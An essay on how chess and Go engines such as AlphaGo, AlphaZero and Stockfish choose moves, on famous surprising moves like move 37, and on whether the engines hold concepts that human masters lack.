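# Creative play by chess and Go engines and what it shows about their concepts

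## How the engines choose moves, and what it means for them to represent something

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves in those games, and the strongest are far better than any human player. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Go engines took longer to beat the best humans. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid and compete to surround territory. For years the best Go programs played no better than strong amateurs, but in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

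Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that AlphaGo played a few highly surprising moves, which some commentators called beautiful and creative, and that Go players now study its games for ideas. An engine that plays moves no master would play may understand something that no master understands. Whether it does depends on how it chooses its moves, and on what it would take for anything inside it to count as an idea about the position.

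### Search and hand-written evaluation

Most game-playing programs combine a search function, which tries out sequences of moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores the resulting positions. Plaat traces the design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Programs need both functions because the games are too large to play out in full. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives rough figures of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. The search can stop early if the evaluation is good, and it can skip most moves if the program guesses well which ones deserve attention.

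People wrote the evaluation by hand in Deep Blue and its successors. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The program scored a position with a weighted sum, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature of the position and each w is its weight. The features included material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and outposts (squares from which enemy pawns cannot chase a piece away). The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so the program played out any pending captures and checks before using it. The program relied on searching quickly, using a method called alpha-beta that discards a line of play once another line is provably at least as good.

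A hand-written evaluation is a weighted sum of features, and a chess teacher would recognise nearly every one of them. If the program overvalues outposts, a programmer can find the weight responsible and lower it. Two programs with the same features can still choose different moves if their weights differ. It is mostly clear which concepts went into such an engine, because people put them there.

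### The policy network and the value network

DeepMind replaced the hand-written parts with neural networks, which are very large formulas that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. A network processes a position in layers, and each layer produces numbers, called its activations, that nobody names in advance.

The policy network is the part of an engine that gives each legal move a probability, called its prior, based on the position alone, before any search. For AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games people had played on an online Go server. It predicted the human's move in 57 per cent of positions it had not seen, compared with about 44 per cent for the best earlier result.

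The value network estimates the result of the game from the position alone. When it was trained on human games, it memorised results and did badly on new positions, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share a single result. The team solved this with self-play, in which an engine learns from games against itself. They first improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, then used the improved copy to generate a new set of games. They took 30 million positions from these, each from a different game, and trained the value network to predict who had won.

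AlphaGo's self-improved policy network beat the human-trained one in more than 80 per cent of their games, yet AlphaGo as a whole played better when its priors came from the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a wider range of promising moves, whereas the self-improved network concentrates on one move. AlphaGo's priors therefore predicted what human experts would play, while its evaluations came from self-play. A very low prior meant roughly that a strong human was unlikely to play the move. This is what people mean when they cite the low prior of move 37, the most famous surprise of the Lee Sedol match.

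### Self-play from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero was trained without any human games. Its only input was the stones on the board, whereas earlier versions also used some hand-designed features, and it had one network instead of two (DeepMind, 2017). That network has two outputs, so we can still refer to its policy network and value network as parts of it.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training as a loop. The network starts with random weights. The engine plays a game against itself, running a search before each move, and at the end the rules of Go determine the winner. The training procedure then adjusts the network so as to reduce the quantity

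(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result that the network predicted. The first term therefore shrinks as the prediction improves. In the second term, p(a) is the prior of move a and π(a) is the share of attention that the search gave to that move. This term shrinks as the priors come to resemble what the search preferred. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches, which are stronger for it, and the loop begins again.

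After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The team also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it. The team took this as a hint that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". Even if its strategy is different, that doesn't show what the network represents.

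AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game. In chess, it learned to estimate the expected result, including draws. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against the 2016 Stockfish, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. They attribute this to the network, which let AlphaZero focus its much smaller search on the lines that mattered.

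### How the search picks a move

These engines use Monte Carlo tree search, a search that explores some continuations more than others, guided by priors and value estimates. It proceeds in many short passes. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree of positions examined so far. When it reaches a position that the engine has not yet evaluated, the network supplies a value for it and priors for the moves available there. The engine then passes the value back up the path and updates the averages along the way. At every position on the way down, the pass follows the move that maximises

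Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

- Q is the average value of the positions that earlier passes reached through this move.
- P is the move's prior.
- N is the total number of visits so far to all the moves available in this position.
- n is the number of visits to this particular move.
- c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets.

The second half of the expression is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours and the search has rarely visited. The bonus shrinks as visits to the move accumulate, so Q eventually dominates the choice. In a match, the engine plays the move with the most visits once the passes are over. The constant varies between programs. KataGo, an open-source Go engine, uses 1.1 (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

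A made-up example shows how the rule treats an unlikely move. Suppose values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, c is 1.1, and an untried move starts with a Q of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. Ignoring other moves, suppose also that a familiar move has a prior of 0.5 and an average value that stays at 0.10, while a strange move has a prior of 0.01. The search visits the familiar move about 170 times before the strange move's bonus is large enough for the search to try it. If the network then values the resulting position at +0.30, the search returns to the strange move at once, and if deeper search confirms that value, the strange move ends up with most of the visits. If the network values the position at −0.20, the search does not return to the strange move until it has made about 3,200 visits in all. With a prior of 0.0001, the search would not try the strange move at all until it had visited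 the familiar one more than 800,000 times.

A low prior delays the search's exploration of a move but doesn't rule it out, so an engine can play a move that its own policy network rated as improbable. A surprising move may have had a high prior. It may also have had a low prior, and the engine chose it because the value network rated the resulting position highly, or because the search found strong positions several moves deeper after both networks had initially rated the move poorly. Nobody can distinguish these cases from the game's moves alone, but anyone with access to the engine can do so by checking the prior, the first evaluation and the visit counts.

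Training complicates this picture because it feeds the results of search back into the network. During self-play, the engine adds random noise to the priors at the current position, so it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. Wu observed that even a good move found this way might get a poor first evaluation and be dropped, so he made KataGo give such moves a minimum number of visits during training. When a move tried because of the noise turns out well, the search visits it more, training raises its prior, and in later games the network proposes it without the noise. By then, the engine's preference for the move is closer to a habit than to a calculation or, on a more generous reading, closer to knowledge.

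### How the engines differ, and which ones lead

The engines in this debate differ in how much human chess or Go went into them.

| Engine | What tells it where to look first | How it evaluates a position | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue | hand-written rules | hand-written features and weights | alpha-beta |
| AlphaGo | policy network trained on human games | value network trained on self-play, averaged with fast simulated games | Monte Carlo tree search |
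| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | network trained on self-play alone | the same network | Monte Carlo tree search |
| KataGo | network trained on self-play, with some Go-specific inputs | the same network | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Leela Chess Zero | network trained on self-play games | the same network | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Stockfish today | mainly hand-written rules | neural network | alpha-beta |

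KataGo is an in-between case. It starts from random play and uses no human games, but Wu also trained its network to predict the final score and which player would end up owning each point of the board. Go players care about both, so a person had already decided they were worth predicting.

Stockfish has changed since AlphaZero beat it. In 2020 its developers introduced NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions fast enough to run inside an alpha-beta search (announcement cited in *ChessQA*, 2025). Accounts that group Stockfish with the hand-written engines, such as Plaat's, fit the older version. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, rebuilt AlphaZero's method and has since improved on it.

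Stockfish and Leela are the leading chess engines in 2026, and it is no longer settled which is stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stockfish is generally considered the strongest and Leela often finishes close behind, but that a new network design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela and led to victories over Stockfish in major computer tournaments. (The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their expected score; a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four.) The size of the gain deserves some caution because the design is the researchers' own, but the tournament wins are public record. Both engines now evaluate positions with networks whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand, so the question of what such a network represents no longer concerns only DeepMind's programs.

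### What it is for an engine to represent something

The representational content of a system's state is what the state is about, in the sense that the state can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Suppose that in a chess endgame White has two extra pawns, but each side's remaining bishop moves on squares of a different colour, and Black's king and bishop block the pawns for good. The game is a draw with correct play, but AlphaZero's value network outputs +0.7, on a scale where +1 is a White win and 0 is a draw. That number is a state of the computer's memory, and it is about White's prospects in this endgame. Those prospects don't depend on the network's output, so the number can be inaccurate, and here it overrates White's chances.

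The possibility of error distinguishes content from mere connection. An engine's processor warms up as the engine calculates, and it may well run warmer in complicated positions than in simple ones, so an engineer could use the temperature to guess how complicated a position is. But if the processor ran hot in a simple position, nobody would say that the heat was mistaken, only that something else had warmed the processor. The temperature has no standard to meet, whereas the value output does, because training corrected it thousands of times for differing from the result of the game.

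Even for this output, the exact standard is not obvious. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues say they would ideally like to know the result under perfect play, but in practice they estimate the result when their strongest policy network plays both sides. These two results can differ. If AlphaZero, playing Black in the endgame above, usually went wrong and lost, then +0.7 would be a good estimate of how its own games end but a bad estimate of the result under perfect play. Which of the two the number represents is a question for metasemantics, the study of what gives a state or expression its content.

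*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) separates three questions about representation with a story about Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie first asks what the number means, and the bank tells her that it represents her creditworthiness. She then asks what makes it mean that, which is harder to answer. Finally, she points to a single neuron in the middle of the network, whose output is 13,483, and asks what that number means about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole produces an assessment, but Lucie is not convinced.

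Her last question is the most important one for chess and Go. An engine's outputs have fairly clear functions because the designers chose what each one should predict, but nobody specified a target for the activations halfway through the network. If an engine has a concept that no master has, it is presumably somewhere in those activations.

### Concepts, correlations and the inference from new moves

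A concept, as used here, is a reusable way of grouping positions or plans that a player or network can apply to new cases. Showing that a network has one takes more than a correlation. Suppose a researcher finds that some pattern of activations is strong whenever White has a knight on an outpost. The network might be grouping outposts together. But in ordinary games such knights often stand on d5, so the pattern might instead respond to any knight on d5, including one that a pawn is about to chase away. If the network has the concept, the pattern should appear for an outpost on an unusual square and vanish when an enemy pawn becomes able to attack the knight. It should also affect which moves the engine prefers, since a network can hardly be said to apply a grouping it never uses.

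Novel play consists of kinds of move or plan that expert humans did not play or recommend before the engine did, whether they overlooked them or advised against them. The definition refers to kinds because nearly every middlegame position in chess is new, so nearly every middlegame move is new in a trivial sense. AlphaGo Zero is a clear example of novel play. Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board. Silver and colleagues found that during training the program rediscovered several joseki that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations that were previously unknown.

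Novel content is content that human players did not already have and could not simply put together from concepts they had. The second condition rules out easy combinations of familiar concepts. Perhaps no one has a word for "a knight on an outpost while the enemy queen is short of squares", but any club player can understand the phrase immediately, so an engine that tracked this feature would not have gone beyond human concepts. The word "simply" is needed because any property of a chess position can in principle be spelled out as a list of arrangements of pieces on squares. If a list of a million arrangements counted as putting something together from familiar concepts, no content could ever be novel. There is no sharp line between a phrase and such a list, and people disagree about engines partly because they draw it in different places.

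The inference at issue goes from "no master would have played this" to "the engine has a concept no master has", which is a step from how the engine plays to what it represents. People make a similar step with familiar concepts and hardly notice it. Silver and colleagues credit AlphaGo Zero with a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts such as influence, territory and sente (the initiative), based on how it played at successive stages of training. Their description may be fair, but they did not look inside the network for anything that corresponds to territory, and a program could in principle play as though it had the concept while its choices depended on something else. Observers at least know what to look for when the concept is familiar, but when no human has the supposed concept, they have only the strange move from which to infer it.

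Play and content can each be old or new, which leaves four combinations:

- old play with old content
- old play with new content
- new play with old content
- new play with new content

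## The moves that surprised masters, and whether they were creative

Engines astonished experts long before anyone built them around neural networks. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue built up a positional advantage and then left Kasparov no counterplay. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, recount that Kasparov was so surprised that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years. But Deep Blue's hand-written evaluation relied on familiar features, so its surprising play drew on concepts players already knew. AlphaGo and its successors are harder to classify because their networks are learned.

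### Move 37

The most famous move by any engine came in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. Go players count lines inward from the edge of the board. Stones on the third line help secure territory along the side, while stones on the fourth line secure less territory but have more influence, meaning they help the player more in later play in the open centre.

A player makes a shoulder hit by putting a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. This presses the enemy stone towards the edge. The opponent usually extends along the side and takes territory there, while the player who made the shoulder hit builds a wall of stones facing the centre. A shoulder hit against a stone on the third line lands on the fourth and gives the opponent a shallow strip of territory. If the enemy stone is on the fourth line, the shoulder hit lands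 on the fifth and the strip is a row deeper, which players had long regarded as too much to give away. At move 37 AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit on the fifth line.

*The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz's report in *Wired* that the commentators couldn't begin to judge the move. Fan Hui, the European champion, said, "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move."

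The move also puzzled people who had built the program. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes recollections from two of them. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, says that Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and that some people watching thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot recalls watching in DeepMind's London office, where a colleague, Lucas Baker, was explaining the games. Baker paused, taken aback, then tried to work out aloud why AlphaGo had chosen the move. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what its plan might be.

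Google (2016), which owned DeepMind, put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search selected it despite that low prior probability.

It is less clear how good the move was. Silver calls it brilliant and says it made a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive, because a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right position. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, so he and Silver both had a stake in the program. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk gave a different explanation on the day, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). He said Lee had played safe and then made mistakes late in the game, when he was short of time, and he thought those mistakes had caused the defeat. Both accounts could be right, but a stone that proves useful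 a hundred moves later is weak evidence of foresight, since a strong player will find a use for stones already on the board. Better evidence for the move is Silver's report that professionals now consider it a reasonable thing to do.

### Move 78

Lee played a surprising move of his own three days later. AlphaGo had held a strong position for the first half of game 4 when Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones at move 78. AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move and lost the game. The American commentator Michael Redmond called Lee's move brilliant. Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

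The two equal numbers make it hard to infer a new concept from an improbable move. If playing a move that humans would find only once in 10,000 tries showed that a player had a concept other people lacked, then Lee had one too, and nobody has drawn that conclusion about him. The usual explanation is that a great player under pressure looked harder than usual, and he may have found the move using concepts that every professional has.

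Lee's account makes the move look less like a discovery about Go. In his memoir, as described in Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he says he meant the move to make the computer miscalculate and wouldn't have played it against a human. He felt he had cheated, and he played game 5 without such tricks and lost. A rare and surprising move can therefore win a game while owing much of its value to a weakness in one particular opponent. The same caution applies to move 37, although AlphaGo had no information about Lee in particular and wasn't choosing moves to exploit his habits.

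### Corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero kept and dropped

The joseki that AlphaGo Zero played in training are better evidence than a single move in a single game, because the program used them over many games and had never seen a human play. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver says that during 40 days of training the program discovered all the joseki that humans played, whereas the published paper had claimed only several. He adds that top players now study the sequences the program came to prefer and use them as the new norms.

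The best-known change in corner play is the early invasion at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges. When one player has a stone on the 4-4 point, the other can invade underneath it at 3-3 and take the corner, but the first player gets a wall of stones facing outwards. Teachers used to tell students not to do this early in the game because they thought the wall was worth more than the corner. Engines often invade early, and today's professionals do too.

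AlphaGo Zero's departures from human joseki are more interesting because it had rediscovered those sequences first. It played them for a while and then came to prefer others, as a school of human players might have done over a few generations. But a joseki is a sequence of moves, and giving one up is a change of mind about which sequence is better. The early 3-3 invasion takes territory and gives the opponent influence. Go players already had words for both, and they had weighed the trade and rejected it.

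### AlphaZero's chess

AlphaZero's games also surprised chess players. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied them at length in *Game Changer* (2019). They found that AlphaZero often advances a pawn on the edge of the board towards the enemy king, where it takes away squares and is hard to dislodge. It gives up material for active pieces, with no immediate way of winning the material back. It also plays to leave the opponent's pieces with nowhere useful to go.

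One of the ten wins over Stockfish that DeepMind published in December 2017 has all of these traits. AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn in the opening to develop its pieces faster. In the middlegame it pushed its edge pawn to h6, next to Black's king. Stockfish took a second pawn with its queen on move 44, AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and the queen retreated to the corner square h8, where its only way out was along the long diagonal. AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight. This left it four points behind by the usual count (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), which normally loses. But on move 49 it moved its other rook to f6, blocking the diagonal. The black queen had two legal moves left, and White could capture it after either. Stockfish was effectively playing without its strongest piece, and it finally gave up the queen for the rook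 and lost.

A club player can follow every step of this, because trapped pieces, open diagonals and sacrifices for activity are all in the textbooks. AlphaZero was unusual in how much material it would give up and how long it would play on before benefiting.

Critics have also disputed how strong AlphaZero's opponent, Stockfish, was. AlphaZero finished the 2017 match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics, including one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that Stockfish had to spend exactly one minute on every move, had too little memory for the number of processors it was using, and had no opening book (a stored library of good opening moves). DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in the later 1,000-game match, where each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero still won clearly. It also won when Stockfish had an opening book. The general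 result therefore stands, but the game above comes from the 2017 match, and a handicapped opponent may lose to a sacrifice that a better one would refute.

### What human players took over

If the engines' moves were only tricks, professionals would have stopped copying them once opponents learned the answers. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest study of what happened in Go. It used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. A move's quality score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chances it gave away compared with KataGo's own choice. If KataGo's choice would win 54 per cent of the time and the human's move 51 per cent, the score is 97.

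The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty rose too. For each game, the researchers found the first move at which the sequence so far matched no previous game in the database, and after 2016 that move came earlier.

They then used a regression to compare the quality of these novel moves with that of all other moves, controlling for the player and the move number. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11. Novel moves nearly caught up, but on these figures they were still about 0.09 points worse than the rest. This result is more modest than the paper's title, which suggests that novelty improved play.

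This sort of novelty is also easy to achieve. More than half of the novel moves came before move 10, and by move 21 the sequence was new in 99 per cent of games. A familiar position reached by a new order of moves would count as novel, so novelty in this sense doesn't amount to a new kind of move.

The study's tests for memorisation are more informative about concepts. If players had only memorised the engine's moves, they should have played no better than before once a game left the memorised lines. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved, although the position was almost always new by then, and so did players' replies just after an opponent had left the engine's line. When the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the database and dated them just before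 AlphaGo's victory, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

Memorisation could explain some of this, since a player may have learned the engine's second choice or another engine's first choice. But the results as a whole suggest that professionals learned something they could use in new cases, perhaps a new concept or a better sense of how much an outward-facing wall is worth.

There is good evidence that the engines caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite players' decisions in chess, describes a natural experiment in Go: Korean players who had no access to the new engines during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. In chess, by contrast, the paper found that the quality of top players' moves rose steadily over four decades, with no clear acceleration when neural-network engines arrived. Chess professionals had already been training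 with superhuman engines for years, which may be why they had less to learn from AlphaZero.

#### Whether human play has become more alike

Reports from 2026 disagree about whether professional Go has become more varied or less. An article in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo (2026) cites Hong Soon-man of Yonsei University, who scored games played since the 1960s from 0 to 1 for how many new moves they contained. The score was between 0.3 and 0.4 in 2015 and rose to nearly 0.6 after AlphaGo. Kim Ji-seok, a professional of the highest rank, told the paper that openings have become more varied.

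By contrast, Michelle Kim's report for *MIT Technology Review*, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), describes players who train by copying engines. It quotes Lee Sedol, now retired, who says that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. According to a summary in AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, the former world number one Ke Jie has complained that openings have become repetitive. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the engine's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. A study by a different Shin and his co-authors found agreement of about 40 per cent in the first 60 moves, across all professionals since 1950. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, so neither shows how far Shin Jin-seo has moved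 towards the engine.

Professional players' moves have become more like the engines' over time. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large database of professional games, found that agreement with engine moves over the first 50 moves grew very significantly after 2016.

These findings are compatible because novelty and diversity are different measures. If every professional adopts the same new opening in the same year, play that year is highly novel but less diverse than before. The period studied also matters. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) tracked changes in the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption, smaller than the burst of new openings in the early twentieth century. Two moves are too few to capture most joseki (standard corner sequences),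 so his result is weak evidence about how those changed.

Engines may not be the main reason for any sameness, either. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, notes that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, a process that began before engines played well.

The evidence from chess is opinion rather than measurement. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a survey of chess experts in which 60 per cent agreed that relying heavily on AI has reduced differences in style.

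#### Whether players understand what they copied

Professionals have adopted more than openings from the engines. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the different parts of a position depend on one another. The researchers record these dependencies in a matrix and define the position's "strategic tension" as the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. In games from 1980 to 2026, professionals who had learned from AI maintained more tension than earlier ones, close to the engines' own level.

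This could mean that people have absorbed something general about how engines play. An official of the Korean Go association gave Segye Ilbo (2026), another South Korean newspaper, a less flattering explanation for a related change, the increase in fighting in the centre. The official said that players follow an engine's line as far as they can, and a fight often breaks out when they can't continue it. Some of the extra tension may therefore arise because players can't keep copying the engine.

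The same newspaper reports that players have nearly abandoned the old joseki but still can't explain many of the engine moves that replaced them. Kim's report quotes Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, as saying that top players have not yet been able to deduce the general principles behind AI moves. One leading professional told Kim that learning from an engine depends less on reasoning through each move than on developing a gut feeling. So players can adopt a move and win with it without understanding why the engine chose it. If professionals could state a new principle they had learned from engines, that would be some evidence that the engines had a concept that people could learn. Mostly they can't, which could equally be because the concept is very hard to grasp or because there is no principle to find.

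### Whether the play was creative

Silver says that move 37 was a clear case of a computer being creative. Plaat recalls that game programs did things that seemed new and at times creative, even though his teachers had told him that a computer could never do anything new because it is deterministic. Whether what the programs did was creative depends on what creativity requires.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, gave the most widely used definition of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990): an idea is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new only to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Move 37 seems to meet all three criteria. Fan Hui had never seen such a move, the commentators were baffled, and professionals came to respect it. The joseki are a stronger case because their value doesn't rest on a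 single game. Lee's move 78 also qualifies, if a move can be valuable because it works against one opponent.

These criteria apply to the move and not to how the player found it, so meeting them doesn't show what AlphaGo represented when it chose the move. Two moves could be equally new, surprising and valuable even if one came from a deep new idea and the other from a very long calculation.

In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina argues that AlphaGo has one important part of creative problem solving and lacks another. She borrows her standard from comparative psychology, where researchers ask whether an ape or a crow has solved a problem by insight or by trial and error. One mark of insight is that the animal tries out possible actions in its mind before it acts. Halina argues that AlphaGo does something similar, since Monte Carlo tree search builds and evaluates scenarios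 before the program chooses a move. Another mark is that the animal can use what it knows in one domain to solve a problem in another. AlphaGo can't do this because it can only play Go.

If Halina is right, selective calculation is part of what makes the program creative, so showing that search found a move would not show that the move was uncreative. It would still count against the idea that the network had a new concept. Her argument challenges the contrast people often draw between creativity and calculation. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, writes that Go has so many possible positions that AlphaGo has to be "creative, not just calculative". The number of positions does show that AlphaGo cannot examine them all, but a program can still choose a move by calculating selectively.

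In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), Sean Dorrance Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, holds that the highest kind of creative achievement changes a community's understanding of what is good. When Arnold Schoenberg gave up traditional harmony, he persuaded some listeners that music could be good in a new way, rather than writing better music by the existing standard. This required a society that took him seriously as someone with a vision. AlphaGo can find better ways to win, but it can't change the standard for success because the game fixes that in advance.

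One can reply that Go players had standards besides winning. They thought some moves elegant and others crude, and their teachers passed these judgments on. Engines have changed many of these judgments. During the match, the Korean commentator Song Taegon remarked that people were starting to rethink moves they had regarded as bad. But the players changed their own standards after seeing that the moves won games, and winning was the standard that stayed fixed, so Kelly's argument holds up reasonably well. His argument is about what counts as creativity, however, and an engine could fail his test and still have concepts that no human has.

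Hassabis also thinks move 37 fell short of the highest kind of creativity. He calls it a glimpse of AI's potential but says true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go. This is another, different standard, and the many new ideas professionals have had about Go wouldn't meet it either.

#### Engines built to be creative

Later work has tried to make engines more creative. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero players that share one network, and rewarded them for playing differently from each other. As a group, they solved twice as many hard puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. Choosing the best-suited team member for each opening added 50 Elo points. Ordinary self-play evidently settles on one good way of playing and leaves others untried.

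Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a model to compose puzzles, rewarding it for uniqueness, realism, variety and counter-intuitive solutions. They computed these rewards partly from chess engines' search statistics. The share of generated puzzles that met their test for counter-intuitiveness rose from 0.22 to 2.5 per cent, and human experts rated a selection as more creative than puzzles from published books.

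Both projects produced results that people find creative, and neither needed new concepts. A puzzle is surprising when the right move looks wrong at first but proves right after longer analysis. A program can measure the difference between the early and later evaluations of the move, even if the position contains only pins, forks and trapped kings.

#### Exploring a conceptual space and transforming it

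In *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998), Boden distinguishes three ways of being creative, and these distinctions are more useful here than her definition. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The second is to explore a conceptual space, meaning an established style of thinking with its own rules, such as a school of painting or a branch of chemistry. Exploring it means finding possibilities that the rules already allowed but nobody had noticed. The third is to transform the space by changing one of its defining rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. One of her examples is Schoenberg, who dropped the requirement that a piece of music have a home key.

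Combination and exploration can't yield novel content. People can put together a combination of familiar ideas from concepts they already have. An explorer reaches an unvisited part of a conceptual space by using the concepts that define it, so anyone who has those concepts can describe what the explorer found. If an engine has novel content, its conceptual space must differ from ours in a way that only a transformation could bridge.

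Whether move 37 was transformational depends on which space we have in mind. If the rules of Go define it, every legal move lies inside it and no engine will ever transform anything. If the teachings of Go masters define it, move 37 was outside, because it broke a rule that every player had learned, to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line. Dharna and colleagues come close to calling the move transformational on these grounds when they credit such programs with ideas that no human had produced. So do Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, who name the move as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines had. But players already understood each term in the rule, as well as its negation, so they could have described a fifth-line shoulder hit in 2015, though they would have called it a bad move.

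A transformation may therefore just lift a prohibition, so that players accept moves they could already describe. Or it may add a dimension, which is a way of grouping positions that players did not have and could not easily build from the groupings they had. Only the second kind implies novel content.

Google wrote after the match that AlphaGo finds solutions which humans "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". Humans had been trained not to play the fifth-line shoulder hit, the early 3-3 invasion and most of AlphaZero's sacrifices. They were surprised that the engines rated these moves as good.

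The engine's reason for the verdict is a separate question. Suppose that AlphaGo Zero rates fifth-line shoulder hits highly in some positions and poorly in others, and that professionals can find no difference between the two groups in territory, influence, safety or anything else they have a word for. If no tactical sequence that a longer search would find explains the difference, and the network sorts new positions consistently in the same way, there would be a case for saying that it has a grouping Go players lack. The record of the Lee Sedol match does not provide enough evidence to make that case.

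## The view that engines have concepts humans lack

Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies how to interpret neural networks, thinks that machines represent things people do not, and she often uses move 37 as her example. She mostly wants to know how people could learn from such machines. The philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued separately that AI systems could have content that no human language expresses, and they ask what it would take to understand such systems at all.

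### Kim's two overlapping spaces

Kim described her view in a 2022 keynote at a machine-learning conference, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). She draws two overlapping circles, H for everything humans have a representation for and M for everything machines have a representation for. The part of M outside the overlap, M−H, contains what only machines represent. Kim puts move 37 there and hopes that a shared language will eventually enlarge the overlap.

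This is a hypothesis about the move, and Kim doesn't claim to have confirmed it. In a Stanford lecture the following year, *Model Interpretability & Editing* (Kim, 2023), she called AlphaGo an alien she wanted to talk to. She also warned the students that by the end of the lecture they still wouldn't know how it had come up with move 37.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint Kim co-authored, treats the circles roughly as what humans know and what machines know. On that reading, M−H includes new connections between existing concepts as well as new concepts. A player who realises that an advanced edge pawn is worth more when the enemy queen is far away has made a new connection between familiar concepts. M−H could therefore contain a great deal even if no engine had any new concepts.

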